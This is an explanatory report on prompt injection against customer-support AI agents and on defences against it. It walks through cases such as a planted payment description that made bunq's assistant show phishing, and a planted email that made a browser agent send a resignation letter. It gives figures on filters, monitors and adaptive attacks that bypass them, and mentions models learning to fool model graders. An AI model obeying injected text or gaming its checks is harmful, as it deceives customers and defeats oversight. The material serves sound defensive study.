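Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe an attack on the bank bunq that needed no harmful tool call. Their security company, Blue41, tested it on the assistant that bunq offers its more than 20 million customers to answer questions about their accounts. The researchers sent €0.02 to a customer account and wrote an injection in the payment's description field.

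The attack took effect only when the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions. The assistant then fetched the list, including the description that contained the planted text, and the text influenced its answer. In the demonstration, the assistant showed the customer what looked like a request from the bank to reconfirm their identity. This was a phishing message, which impersonates a trusted organisation to get someone to give up credentials or money.

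This message came from the bank's assistant in the bank's own app, and the assistant could refer to the customer's real transactions. Phishing emails usually come from a suspicious address and contain little information about the recipient. Sending two cents to each of 1,000 customers would cost €20, although the attacker would need the customers' account details.

In terms of the stage model, the injection reached the context and the model followed it, but the attacker would gain nothing until the customer acted on the false request. Vissers and Van hamme ran a controlled demonstration and report no victims, so there is no evidence of how many customers would have believed the message. They also don't report how many times they tried the attack or how often it failed.

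Bunq's existing filters for suspicious text caught a crude injection with high confidence. The injection that worked got past them because it resembled ordinary transaction data and contained no obvious command. Payment descriptions are difficult to screen because people write all sorts of things in them. After the test, the researchers discussed several remedies with the bank, including keeping unneeded fields out of the context and restricting links in replies. They report that the changes resolved the problem.

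Blue41 published the story as a case study for its own services, so it may overstate the severity. The basic weakness is still plausible, given what Ye and colleagues found about planted text that reads like a user's request.

A read-only assistant can therefore cause harm even if it cannot move money. This assistant's most dangerous ability was speaking to customers in the bank's name, and an operator who judged the risk by listing its tools would have rated it as safe.

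### The McDonald's and Chipotle claims

In 2026, viral posts claimed that customer chatbots at McDonald's and Chipotle had gone off-script. The companies or their sources denied the claims, and Fast Company reported in its headline that the McDonald's bot had not gone rogue.

The posts were very weak evidence. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before taking a screenshot, and an image of a chat shows nothing about what the company's software did. A company's denial isn't proof either, since it would rather not admit that its chatbot misbehaved. The Instagram attacks were easier to verify because strangers could see the defaced accounts and Meta confirmed the flaw in filings to state officials.

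False stories of this kind are easy to believe because true ones sound similar. Willison wrote that he had trouble believing the Instagram story until he saw several sources confirm it. An operator should count a reported chatbot failure as an attack only after seeing a server log, a changed record, a statement from the company or at least confirmation from an independent person who reproduced the result.

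### How common attacks are

Unit 42 (in March 2026) and SC Media reported instructions planted on live websites. These instructions show that attackers target AI agents outside the laboratory, but not how often the attacks succeed.

The public evidence is not enough to calculate what share of support conversations contain an injection, or what share of injections partly or fully succeed. Scans of websites count planted text but not the agents that read it. Zenity's scan covered agents, with no count of the attacks on them. Meta's filings give the number of victims of a single flaw, but not how many legitimate recovery requests the tool handled in the same weeks.

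The choice of unit can also change how these cases compare. In a database of incidents, the Instagram attacks might appear as one entry, the same as the bunq demonstration, which had no victims. A count of people harmed would include up to 20,225 from the Instagram attacks and none from the other cases in this section. If the Instagram attacks don't qualify as prompt injection, a strict count would exclude them, leaving no confirmed victims among these cases.

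That last result should not reassure anyone much. It reflects which attacks become public as well as which attacks occur.

### Why the public cases are a biased sample

Published demonstrations show which attacks are possible, but they are weak evidence of how the average agent would fare, because researchers publish the attacks that work. Zenity, Blue41 and Capsule all had a reason to announce a striking success, and Zenity and Blue41 sell protection against the problem they demonstrated. A researcher who fails to break a well-built support agent has no talk to give and usually earns no bounty. The same selection affects bug-bounty work on support chatbots from Intigriti, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

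Many real attacks are never made public. A shop that loses $100 to a manipulated refund has little reason to tell anyone, and it may not know about the attack, because the log would show a normal refund to a real customer. Attackers also keep quiet as long as a method still earns them money. If reports are accurate, people discussed the Instagram flaw on Telegram for about two months before the press noticed it.

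What the public learns about these attacks largely depends on visible damage and legal duties to disclose. The Instagram attacks made the news when propaganda appeared on the account of a former president's White House. Meta's first public statement didn't give the number of victims, and according to The Decoder, the company initially resisted calling the incident a data breach. The number, 20,225, became public because Meta had to notify state officials about exposed personal data. An attack that cost a company money without exposing anyone's data might not have led to such a notice.

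Partial successes are the least likely to be reported. Meta's letters to the states left out accounts where two-factor authentication had stopped the intruder, which was reasonable because the letters were meant to warn people whose data was at risk. The larger total of 34,000 came to light only through internal documents that Isaac and Tan obtained. Without the leak, the public record would have suggested that nearly every attack ended in a takeover, when the real proportion may have been closer to three in five.

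Classification errors can lead to both overcounting and undercounting of attacks. An automated database can record a researcher's test as actual harm, a viral post can describe an attack that never happened, and a real account takeover can be given a label that the person who coined the term rejects. The cases are therefore best treated as examples of how attacks proceed and what stops them, not as evidence of how often they happen.

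### The cases side by side

| Case | What the agent could do | Entry channel | Furthest stage reached | What stopped or limited it | Harm | Real attack or demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April–May 2026 | Send password-reset links | Chat, with attackers posing as account owners | Takeover of up to 20,225 accounts; more than 3,500 usernames changed | Two-factor authentication at login; Meta then disabled the tool | Stolen and defaced accounts, exposed personal data | Real attack, though possibly not prompt injection |
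| Copilot Studio replica of the McKinsey agent, 2025 | Search company data and reply to customers | Messages from outside the company | Agent sent out complete customer records | Microsoft blocked the injection used | None, because the records were test data | Demonstration |
| Salesforce Einstein, 2025 | Update contact records | Public web form | Agent changed all contacts' email addresses | Attack required an optional action; Salesforce said it was working on a fix | None reported | Demonstration |
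| bunq, 2026 | Read transactions and answer customers | Payment description | Assistant showed a phishing message | Customer still had to act on it; later changes to the assistant | None reported | Demonstration |
| Copilot Studio and Agentforce, April 2026 | Read company data | Public forms | Data sent out | Patches from both vendors | No named victim | Researchers' finding, which the OECD database lists as an incident |
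| McDonald's and Chipotle, 2026 | Chat with customers | Chat, according to the posts | None established | Not applicable | None established | Neither; the companies or their sources denied the claims |

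## Training the model and filtering what it reads

Bunq's filters caught a crude injection but missed one that resembled ordinary payment data. Such filters are one of several defences that rely on a model's judgement before the agent acts. The developer can train the agent's model to resist injections. The operator can mark untrusted text, or have a second model inspect the incoming text or the agent's proposed tool call. These defences make an injection less likely to work, but none can guarantee that it will fail.

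### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that injections succeed largely because models give a stranger's text the same priority as the operator's. They proposed training models to rank the operator's instructions first, the user's messages second and text from tools last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For instance, a car dealer's chatbot should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for $1.

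The training examples covered both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, the researchers took a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into parts and placed the parts at different levels of the ranking. They then trained the model to respond as it would have to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. In one example, the operator asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text is a command to become a greeting bot. The correct answer lists the verbs in the command.

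The researchers trained a second model to create examples of indirect injection by planting instructions in search results, and rewarded it for confusing the first model. They then trained the first model to give the same answer it had given when the results were clean. They treated every instruction in a tool result as illegitimate, so the model did not have to judge each one.

GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted many more attacks after this training, including injections in types of tool output it hadn't been trained on. The training worked much better than describing the ranking in the system message, so an operator can't get the same protection through instructions alone. However, the model refused more harmless requests in two tests built to resemble attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working.

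The ranking helps against the note on Maya's order, because the agent should not take commands from a delivery note. It helps less against a false statement of fact, such as a note saying that Maya has changed her address.

### Rewarding one answer over another

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) write in *SecAlign* that earlier training methods showed a model the right response to an injection but never the wrong one. Their method uses preference training, which teaches the model to favour the right response over the wrong one.

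Each example contains an input, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. In one, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data specifies that it should test whether a number is prime. The researchers add an unrelated question to the data about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. The added question and its answer come from elsewhere in the same public dataset, so software can assemble the examples without human labelling.

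Training then minimises this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(good | x) / π₀(good | x)) − log(π(bad | x) / π₀(bad | x)) ] )

Here x is the input with the injection, π is the probability that the model now assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly changes in these probabilities affect the loss. At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the log probability of the good answer by 5 and lowers that of the bad answer by 15, the bracket becomes 20. Multiplying by β gives 2, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.13.

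The bad answer has to appear in the formula because a language model can write so many different replies that making one more likely hardly affects the others. Chen and colleagues compared SecAlign with StruQ, an earlier method that trains only on good answers. The average log probability of the bad answers was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign.

Another test checked whether an injection could make a model begin its reply with a particular word. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the strongest automated attack worked in 97% of cases without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. Simple handwritten attacks never worked against SecAlign. Getting a model to print a word is much easier to measure than getting it to complete a refund, so these results provide little evidence about tool calls.

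SecAlign also assumes that the data contains no instructions worth following. That is true of a delivery note but not of a chat message, where customers make legitimate requests. The method is therefore better suited to protecting Maya from an outsider than to protecting the shop from a dishonest customer.

### How the laboratories train models now

Newer training methods use attacks that adapt to the model as it learns. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5-Mini this way. Each task starts with a higher-ranked instruction, such as an order never to reveal a PIN. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, sees the result and revises the message. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final message several times, and a short program rewards the answers that obey the higher-ranked instruction.

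The researchers kept the tasks easy so that failures would reflect the conflict between instructions, not the difficulty of the tasks. They used a program to grade the model because a model can learn to fool a model that grades it.

A model could still earn rewards by refusing everything. To prevent this, some tasks look forbidden but aren't, such as a request for a password that the instructions say is not confidential. Refusing these tasks counts as a failure. When the researchers left them out, the model's average score for handling legitimate requests fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

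OpenAI's current ranking has a "developer" level between OpenAI's own system messages and the user, and a shop's instructions would normally go there. The training raised the share of correct responses from 83% to 95% in a test of conflicts between developer and user. Resistance to an internal set of injections in tool results rose from 44% to 100%, but on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2 it rose only from 88% to 91%. The internal attacks were fixed in advance, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model is immune to new ones. The training also made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model, o1, falling from 71% to 66%.

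Anthropic described a similar approach when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. It places injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to follow them, even when they sound urgent or official.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company trains an automated attacker against its browser agent. The attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one attack it found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss instead. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked, so that the next version resists them.

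Most shops buy a model and can't train it like this, but they can still benefit from the training by putting text in the right place. If the shop's software pastes order notes into the system message, the model has been trained to give those notes the highest priority.

### Marking untrusted text

An operator can also change how untrusted text looks to the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) presents three ways to do this. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text. Marking spreads a special symbol throughout it. Encoding rewrites the text in a code that the model can read, such as Base64. In each case, the operator tells the model in its instructions that text in this form is only data.

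The shop could, for example, replace every space in Maya's delivery note with an unusual symbol and tell the agent never to follow instructions that contain it. A model can easily lose track of a label at the top of a long record, but the symbol appears between all the words of the note.

Google tried a version of this on emails, inserting a special token every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the method worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected commands, which made the model less likely to react to them. The inserted tokens therefore seem to have helped more by disrupting the attack's wording than by showing the model where the text came from. The model could still summarise the emails reasonably well, but the researchers expected the defence to work poorly in some languages.

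Marking makes the model less likely to follow injected instructions but can't guarantee that it won't, because the model reads the marks, like role markers, as additional tokens in its input. Persuasive wording in the note can still outweigh them.

### Filters that score incoming text

A filter, or classifier, is a separate model that scores how much a text resembles an injection. When the agent looks up Maya's order, the shop's software sends the record to the filter before adding it to the context. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 handles a long record in segments of up to 512 tokens, and the software can use the highest segment score for the whole record. If that score passes a threshold, often 0.5, the software drops the record or asks a person to review it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless text.

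*Passing the Test You Trained On*, an October 2026 preprint by Zhuowen Liu (who was not involved in the study of attacks on coding agents), provides independent figures. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 675 of τ-bench's shop and airline tasks and collected 1,533 harmless tool results. Liu then created 584 infected results by adding injections to product names, which a marketplace seller could do. Liu ran 15 filters on these results and on tool results from AgentDojo.

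| Filter | Harmless results flagged, τ-bench | Tasks with a false alarm, τ-bench | Injections missed, τ-bench | Injections missed, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.2% | 26.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.1% | 30.6% |
| Sheltron | 4.4% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 79.9% |
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 20.9% | 47.3% | 97.9% |
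| Prismor-1.5B | 46.2% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 27.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 66.9% | 80.3% | 89.9% | 99.5% |

The two false-alarm columns use each filter's default threshold. For the missed injections, Liu adjusted each threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of harmless results in the same test. This makes the filters look better than they would in practice, because a shop would have to choose its threshold in advance.

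Filters often flagged harmless text that contained no instructions. PIGuard gave its maximum score, 1.00, to a message confirming a password update. Such false alarms could stop a shop's agent from finishing routine account changes. A filter that flagged many harmless results in one benchmark usually did so in the other, so a shop can learn a lot by running a filter on its own records before buying it.

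Success at catching attacks carried over much less well. PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code, but 2.1% in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also included most of the injections Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those no more often than injections it hadn't been trained on. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on tool results with planted instructions. Filters seem to need training on the kind of record they will screen, not just on the wording of attacks.

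Harmless messages can resemble attacks. A customer who writes "ignore my last message, the parcel has arrived" uses a phrase common in injections. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests filters on harmless text about subjects such as security and system prompts. It cautions that the resulting false-alarm rates don't predict those in a deployed system unless the operator knows how common such language is there. A lamp shop will probably see less of it than a company that sells security software.

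A filter that sees only the text may be unable to catch the most convincing attacks. OpenAI writes that such systems usually miss fully developed social-engineering attacks, because spotting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. If a customer claims that a supervisor approved a refund, the shop can check the claim against its approval records, but not from the wording of the message.

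### Checking a proposed tool call

A second model can be used to check the agent's proposed action as well as the text the agent read. Suppose Maya asks about her broken lamp and the agent, after reading the outsider's note, proposes to change her contact email. The software pauses the tool call and gives the second model Maya's messages, the tool's name and the new address to check whether she asked for the change. She didn't, so the software blocks the call.

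In this design, the checker doesn't see the order note, so the note can't influence it directly. But hiding the record also hides information the checker may need. If Maya asks for her money back and the agent proposes a $40 refund, her messages alone don't show whether $40 is the right amount. Showing the checker the whole record would solve that problem but would expose the checker to the same injection.

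Comparing the agent's call with the customer's request also does little against a dishonest customer, because someone who demands an undeserved $100 refund has asked for the same refund the agent proposes. Against this attacker, the checker has to compare the call with the returns policy.

Guo and colleagues tested a related check on written answers. Their output monitor was a second copy of the model that received the ranking of instructions and the whole conversation, then scored from 1 to 5 how well the answer followed the ranking. They paid people to attack easy tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, and let them refine their attempts. Attackers beat the trained model in 11.7% of their assignments without the monitor and 7.1% with it. The tasks involved no refunds or account changes, so the size of the benefit could differ for tool calls. Because the monitor and the agent were the same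 model, an argument that works on one may well work on the other.

Telling a checker what the customer asked for doesn't guarantee better results. Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request along with each tool result. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of injections in the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated filters. These models judged incoming text, not proposed tool calls. Liu asked them about unwanted actions, and one of them caught only 1% of the injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's question. A checker with the same weakness could miss an attack like the one on bunq, where the harm was in the reply.

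### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a shop handles 100,000 conversations a month and 20 of them contain an attack. Its filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the conversations without one. The filter raises 19 correct alerts (0.95 × 20) and about 1,000 false ones (0.01 × 99,980). Only about 1.9% of the alerts are real, although both error rates sound low.

Because attacks are so rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alerts than real ones, which is known as the base-rate problem. Improving detection from 95% to 100% would add one correct alert, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 900 false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 5,000 honest conversations.

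Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a filter that never raised an alert would be right about 99.98% of the shop's conversations. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* makes a similar point about data from the public email competition, where a model that predicted that every attack would fail would be more than 99% accurate.

A good overall ranking score can be misleading too. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues that a detector may separate attacks from harmless prompts reasonably well and still block too many legitimate requests to be usable. Liu found a similar problem with the filter Sheltron. When Liu gave it the user's request, the chance that it scored a random injection above a random harmless result rose from 86% to 91%, but the share of injections it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 20% to 9%. Sheltron's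 documentation doesn't describe this use, which may explain the poor result.

The shop's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it counts texts or conversations. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of individual texts and a conversation contains five of them, it will flag about 4.9% of honest conversations, assuming independent errors, or about 4,900 a month. Even the filters with no false alarms in Liu's τ-bench test might produce some at this scale, because zero false alarms in 675 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4%, or 400 false alerts in 100,000 conversations.

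If the shop blocks everyone the filter flags, it turns away about 53 honest customers for each attack it stops. If staff review every alert instead, the 1,019 reviews take about 51 hours at three minutes each. Few shops would do either to stop 19 attempts, many of which would have failed anyway.

The same filter can be worthwhile if an alert only adds a check before a risky action. If one in twenty of the wrongly flagged customers wants a refund or an account change, only about 50 honest customers a month would face the check. The check has to suit the attack. A code sent to the customer's phone suits an account change, while a suspicious refund should go to staff.

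### What happened when attackers adapted

Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks, but an attacker who knows which filter a shop uses can design attacks to get past it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks, using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, to stop jailbreaks.

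| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording to the prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on good answers | Every case tested |
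| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer good answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text disrupts a hidden task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares tool calls from two runs | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The definition of a successful attack varies between tests, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. In the agent tests, the agent had to carry out an injected task. For StruQ, the model only had to produce a set phrase, and for Data Sentinel, the model had to do a different task from the one assigned.

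In earlier tests, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching. Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the same benchmark, but a stronger attack raised it to 96%. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore very weak evidence that a defense will stop a determined attacker.

MELON is the closest of the 12 to a check on proposed tool calls. It runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool results. If both runs make the same call, MELON attributes it to the tool results rather than the user. In Maya's case, a call to change her email in both runs would suggest that the note caused it. Nasr and colleagues found injections that triggered the harmful call only in the normal run, so there was no matching call for MELON to detect.

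On a selected subset of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated search. This result combines the attempts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show how often one dishonest customer would succeed.

Liu's later AgentDojo test includes PIGuard, which was one of the weakest filters there but the hardest for Nasr and colleagues to bypass. The two findings may be compatible. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo results, and a filter that flags so much is harder to bypass. Liu adjusted the threshold, which removed that advantage.

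Guo and colleagues, who include Nasr, tested the newer kind of training against people who could adapt their attacks. Nasr and colleagues had pointed out that, in image recognition, only training against attacks optimised during training had produced meaningful robustness. GPT-5-Mini's training followed that principle. Attackers beat the original model in 36.2% of assignments and the trained one in 11.7%, even though they made more attempts against the trained model. OpenAI ran this test on its own model with simple tasks, so it doesn't directly re-test the 12 defences, but it suggests that those defences' failure shouldn't count against all training.

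### When imperfect layers still help

Developers of these defences reply that a layer can be useful without being unbeatable. OpenAI says its aim for Atlas is to keep raising the cost of attacks. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they call filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. They gave their attacks large amounts of computing power and say they weren't studying how hard each defence is to break, so their results show that the defences can fail but not how much an attacker would have to spend.

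In tests by Guo and colleagues, the success rate per attempt was 1.5% for the original model, 0.4% after training and 0.2% with the output monitor added. If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker would need on average about 67, 250 and 500 attempts for a first success. At five minutes each, that is about 6, 21 and 42 hours of work. Few people would spend 42 hours on a $100 refund, but a criminal might do so for thousands of customer records.

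The argument also depends on the attacker having to repeat that work each time. If one message works on 200 orders, 42 hours of preparation comes to less than 13 minutes per order. Many filters are free to download, so an attacker can practise against a copy without alerting the shop. An attacker who has to practise in the shop's own chat risks getting the account suspended with each attempt.

An extra layer can also add very little. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, an adaptive attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Guo and colleagues found that several added layers helped the original GPT-5-Mini against fixed attacks, but after the model was trained, they helped only a little and reduced its abilities more. Some layers made the trained model less robust. A shop should therefore test its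 layers together.

Making attacks harder works best when attackers have little to gain. Training and filters can't limit what an attacker gains from a successful attack, but a shop can, for example by having ordinary software enforce its refund limit.

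## Limiting what the agent can do

A refund limit enforced by ordinary software still holds when an injection succeeds against the model. A shop can decide where it needs such limits by assuming that an attacker writes every tool call, then checking which calls the software would accept. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar principle, that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. A support agent can't follow this principle fully, because every customer message is untrusted and some of them should lead to refunds. The shop can still limit which actions a message can trigger, on whose account and for how much money.

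### Whose permissions the agent uses

Least privilege is the practice of giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The fictional shop's agent has far more, because it connects to the account software with one company credential that can change any customer's email address. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting.

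The shop can limit the agent to Maya's account by using her login session, a record on its server that links her browser to her account. The software that carries out tool calls takes the account number from the session, and the tools have no field where the model could enter a different one. If the model requests another customer's order, the order software compares the order's owner with the account in the session and returns nothing. No wording in the chat can change that result.

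Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe two versions of this check for a customer-service chatbot. The shop can ask for the customer's credentials when the agent tries to take an action such as starting a return, or it can block access to other customers' data for the whole session. The session-wide block protects more, since a dishonest customer may want only someone else's address and never attempt a return.

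Neither version stops the note on Maya's order, because the note takes effect in her own session. The agent therefore needs fewer rights than the customer it serves. The shop could remove the email tool and have the agent send customers a link to the settings page. It could also limit the refund tool so that the model supplies only an order number and a reason, while the software works out the amount and pays it to the original card. An injection then couldn't choose the amount or the recipient.

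AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and allows only the calls that a written rule permits. The gateway runs outside the agent's code, so its rules apply however the developer built the agent. It covers only the calls that pass through it, so a second route to the refund system would leave that system exposed.

### Checking a refund and an email change

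When Maya asks for her money back, the model outputs a request to refund order 123, with the reason that the lamp arrived damaged. The refund software then runs four checks to decide whether to pay.

| Check | What the software looks up | Result for order 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The account in the login session and the account on the order | Both are Maya's |
| Eligibility | The delivery date and the returns rule for the item | Delivered 6 days ago; the shop accepts returns for 30 days |
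| Amount | The payment for the order, minus any earlier refunds | $40 − $0 = $40, within the $100 limit |
| Repetition | Pending refunds on the order, and the customer's total refunds over the past 30 days | None pending; the total would be $40, within a $100 monthly limit |

The software reads all of this from fields that neither customers nor outsiders can edit. It approves the refund and records it in a single operation, so that two requests arriving together can't both pass before either is recorded.

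These checks would stop several attacks from earlier sections. A demand for $10,000 on a $149 order fails the amount check. A customer who tries to collect $400 from several small orders gets at most $100 a month. A planted claim that an earlier refund bounced has no effect, because the software checks the payment company's record of that refund.

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit a missing payment check, using a fictional AI travel agent as the example. The agent's instructions forbid it to book a flight without a successful payment. The attacker puts a false payment record into the conversation, and the agent passes the invented payment number to the booking software, which issues the ticket without looking the number up in the payments database. Amit works for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI systems, and he chose the weaknesses in his example.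 His main remedy, however, is an ordinary database lookup that needs no special product.

An email change needs a different check, because the shop has no record of the correct new address. When the agent requests a change, the account software can store it as pending and email the old address, naming the new one. The change takes effect only after Maya approves it on the shop's website.

The approval should happen outside the chat. If the shop instead sent Maya a code to type into the conversation, the note could lead the agent to tell her the code was for her lamp refund, and she might well type it in.

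Some customers have lost access to their old email account, so the shop needs another way to identify them, such as a code sent to a phone number they registered earlier. An attacker will look for the weakest route, which in the Instagram attacks was the recovery tool.

### Planning before reading

Backend checks limit each action separately. Other designs limit how untrusted text can influence which actions the agent chooses. Suppose Maya asks the agent to send her receipt for order 123 to her accountant, whose address is in an email she forwarded last week. An outsider has planted an injection in that email.

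In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, and the software refuses any call that isn't on the list. Here the model would plan to fetch the forwarded email, fetch the receipt, and send the receipt to the accountant. If the email contains an instruction to change Maya's contact address, the software would refuse that call. But the model still fills in the details of the planned calls after reading the email, so the injection could change the recipient or the text of the message.

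A support agent often can't list its actions in advance, because the right one depends on what it finds. Its plan can include branches to handle this, such as refunding an order if it was delivered within 30 days and sending it to staff otherwise. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that untrusted data can still affect which branch the agent takes, though it can't add a new one. For example, a false delivery date could still produce a refund.

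Planning also requires a clear request. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted test tasks by how much the user let outside text decide what the agent should do. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, a fixed attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user had specified the whole task, and in 87.5% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but the same pattern appeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent that asks Maya to name the action she wants gives an attacker less opportunity to redirect it.

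### Two models with different powers

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools.

To send Maya's receipt, the privileged model prompts the quarantined model to extract the accountant's address from the forwarded email. Ordinary software stores the answer under a label such as "$address". The privileged model receives only the label and outputs a request to send the receipt for order 123 to "$address". The software replaces the label with the real address when it carries out the request.

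An injection in the email can no longer change the order number, because Maya supplied that number and the quarantined model never handled it. The injection also can't start an email change. But it can still make the quarantined model return the outsider's address instead of the accountant's, and the software will then send Maya's receipt to the outsider.

### How CaMeL tracks where values came from

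CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, addresses that weakness. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. For the receipt, the program might look like this:

```
email = get_forwarded_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find the accountant's address", email)
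send_receipt(order=123, recipient=address)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. It labels the email as untrusted because an outsider could have written it. The address gets the same label because the quarantined model took it from the email. The interpreter labels the order number as trusted because Maya typed it.

Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the shop's rule for that tool. The rule might allow the agent to send receipts only to an address that Maya has typed or already saved in her account. The address from the email fails this check, so the interpreter stops and asks her to confirm it. The interpreter makes this decision without using a model, so persuasive wording in the email can't affect it.

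CaMeL's protection depends on someone writing these rules and keeping them up to date. If a rule is too loose, the receipt goes to the outsider. If the rules are too strict, customers get constant confirmation requests and may start approving them without reading them.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Ma and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks agents completed with and without CaMeL, and how often an adaptive attacker succeeded. The attacker used a language model to revise its injections and learned only whether each one had worked.

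| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

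CaMeL gave the best overall protection of the ten defences in the study, but on average agents completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the attack success rate fell by 1.3 percentage points, while the share of completed tasks fell by about 30 points. That trade-off would be poor for an agent that handles $40 refunds but might be reasonable for one that could send out the whole customer database.

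*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) states that CaMeL keeps task performance comparable, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, since Ma and colleagues mostly used small, cheap ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extended version of CaMeL tended to reduce task performance less as models improved, and the reduction was modest for the strongest. But general ability isn't the only factor, because DeepSeek V4 Flash completed the most tasks without CaMeL and also had the largest drop with it.

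The effect also depends on the type of task. GPT-5.4-mini completed 70% of travel tasks with or without CaMeL, but CaMeL reduced its completion of team-chat tasks from 95.2% to 42.9%. The study gives no CaMeL results for its shopping tasks, the most relevant ones for a shop. On those tasks, Progent, a defence that restricts the agent to tool calls derived from the user's request, reduced completion to zero for both models tested. ROPE, which tracks where values came from as CaMeL does, did not reduce completion, though some of the study's researchers built it. A shop should therefore measure how much a defence reduces completion of its own customers' requests.

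### When one agent passes text to another

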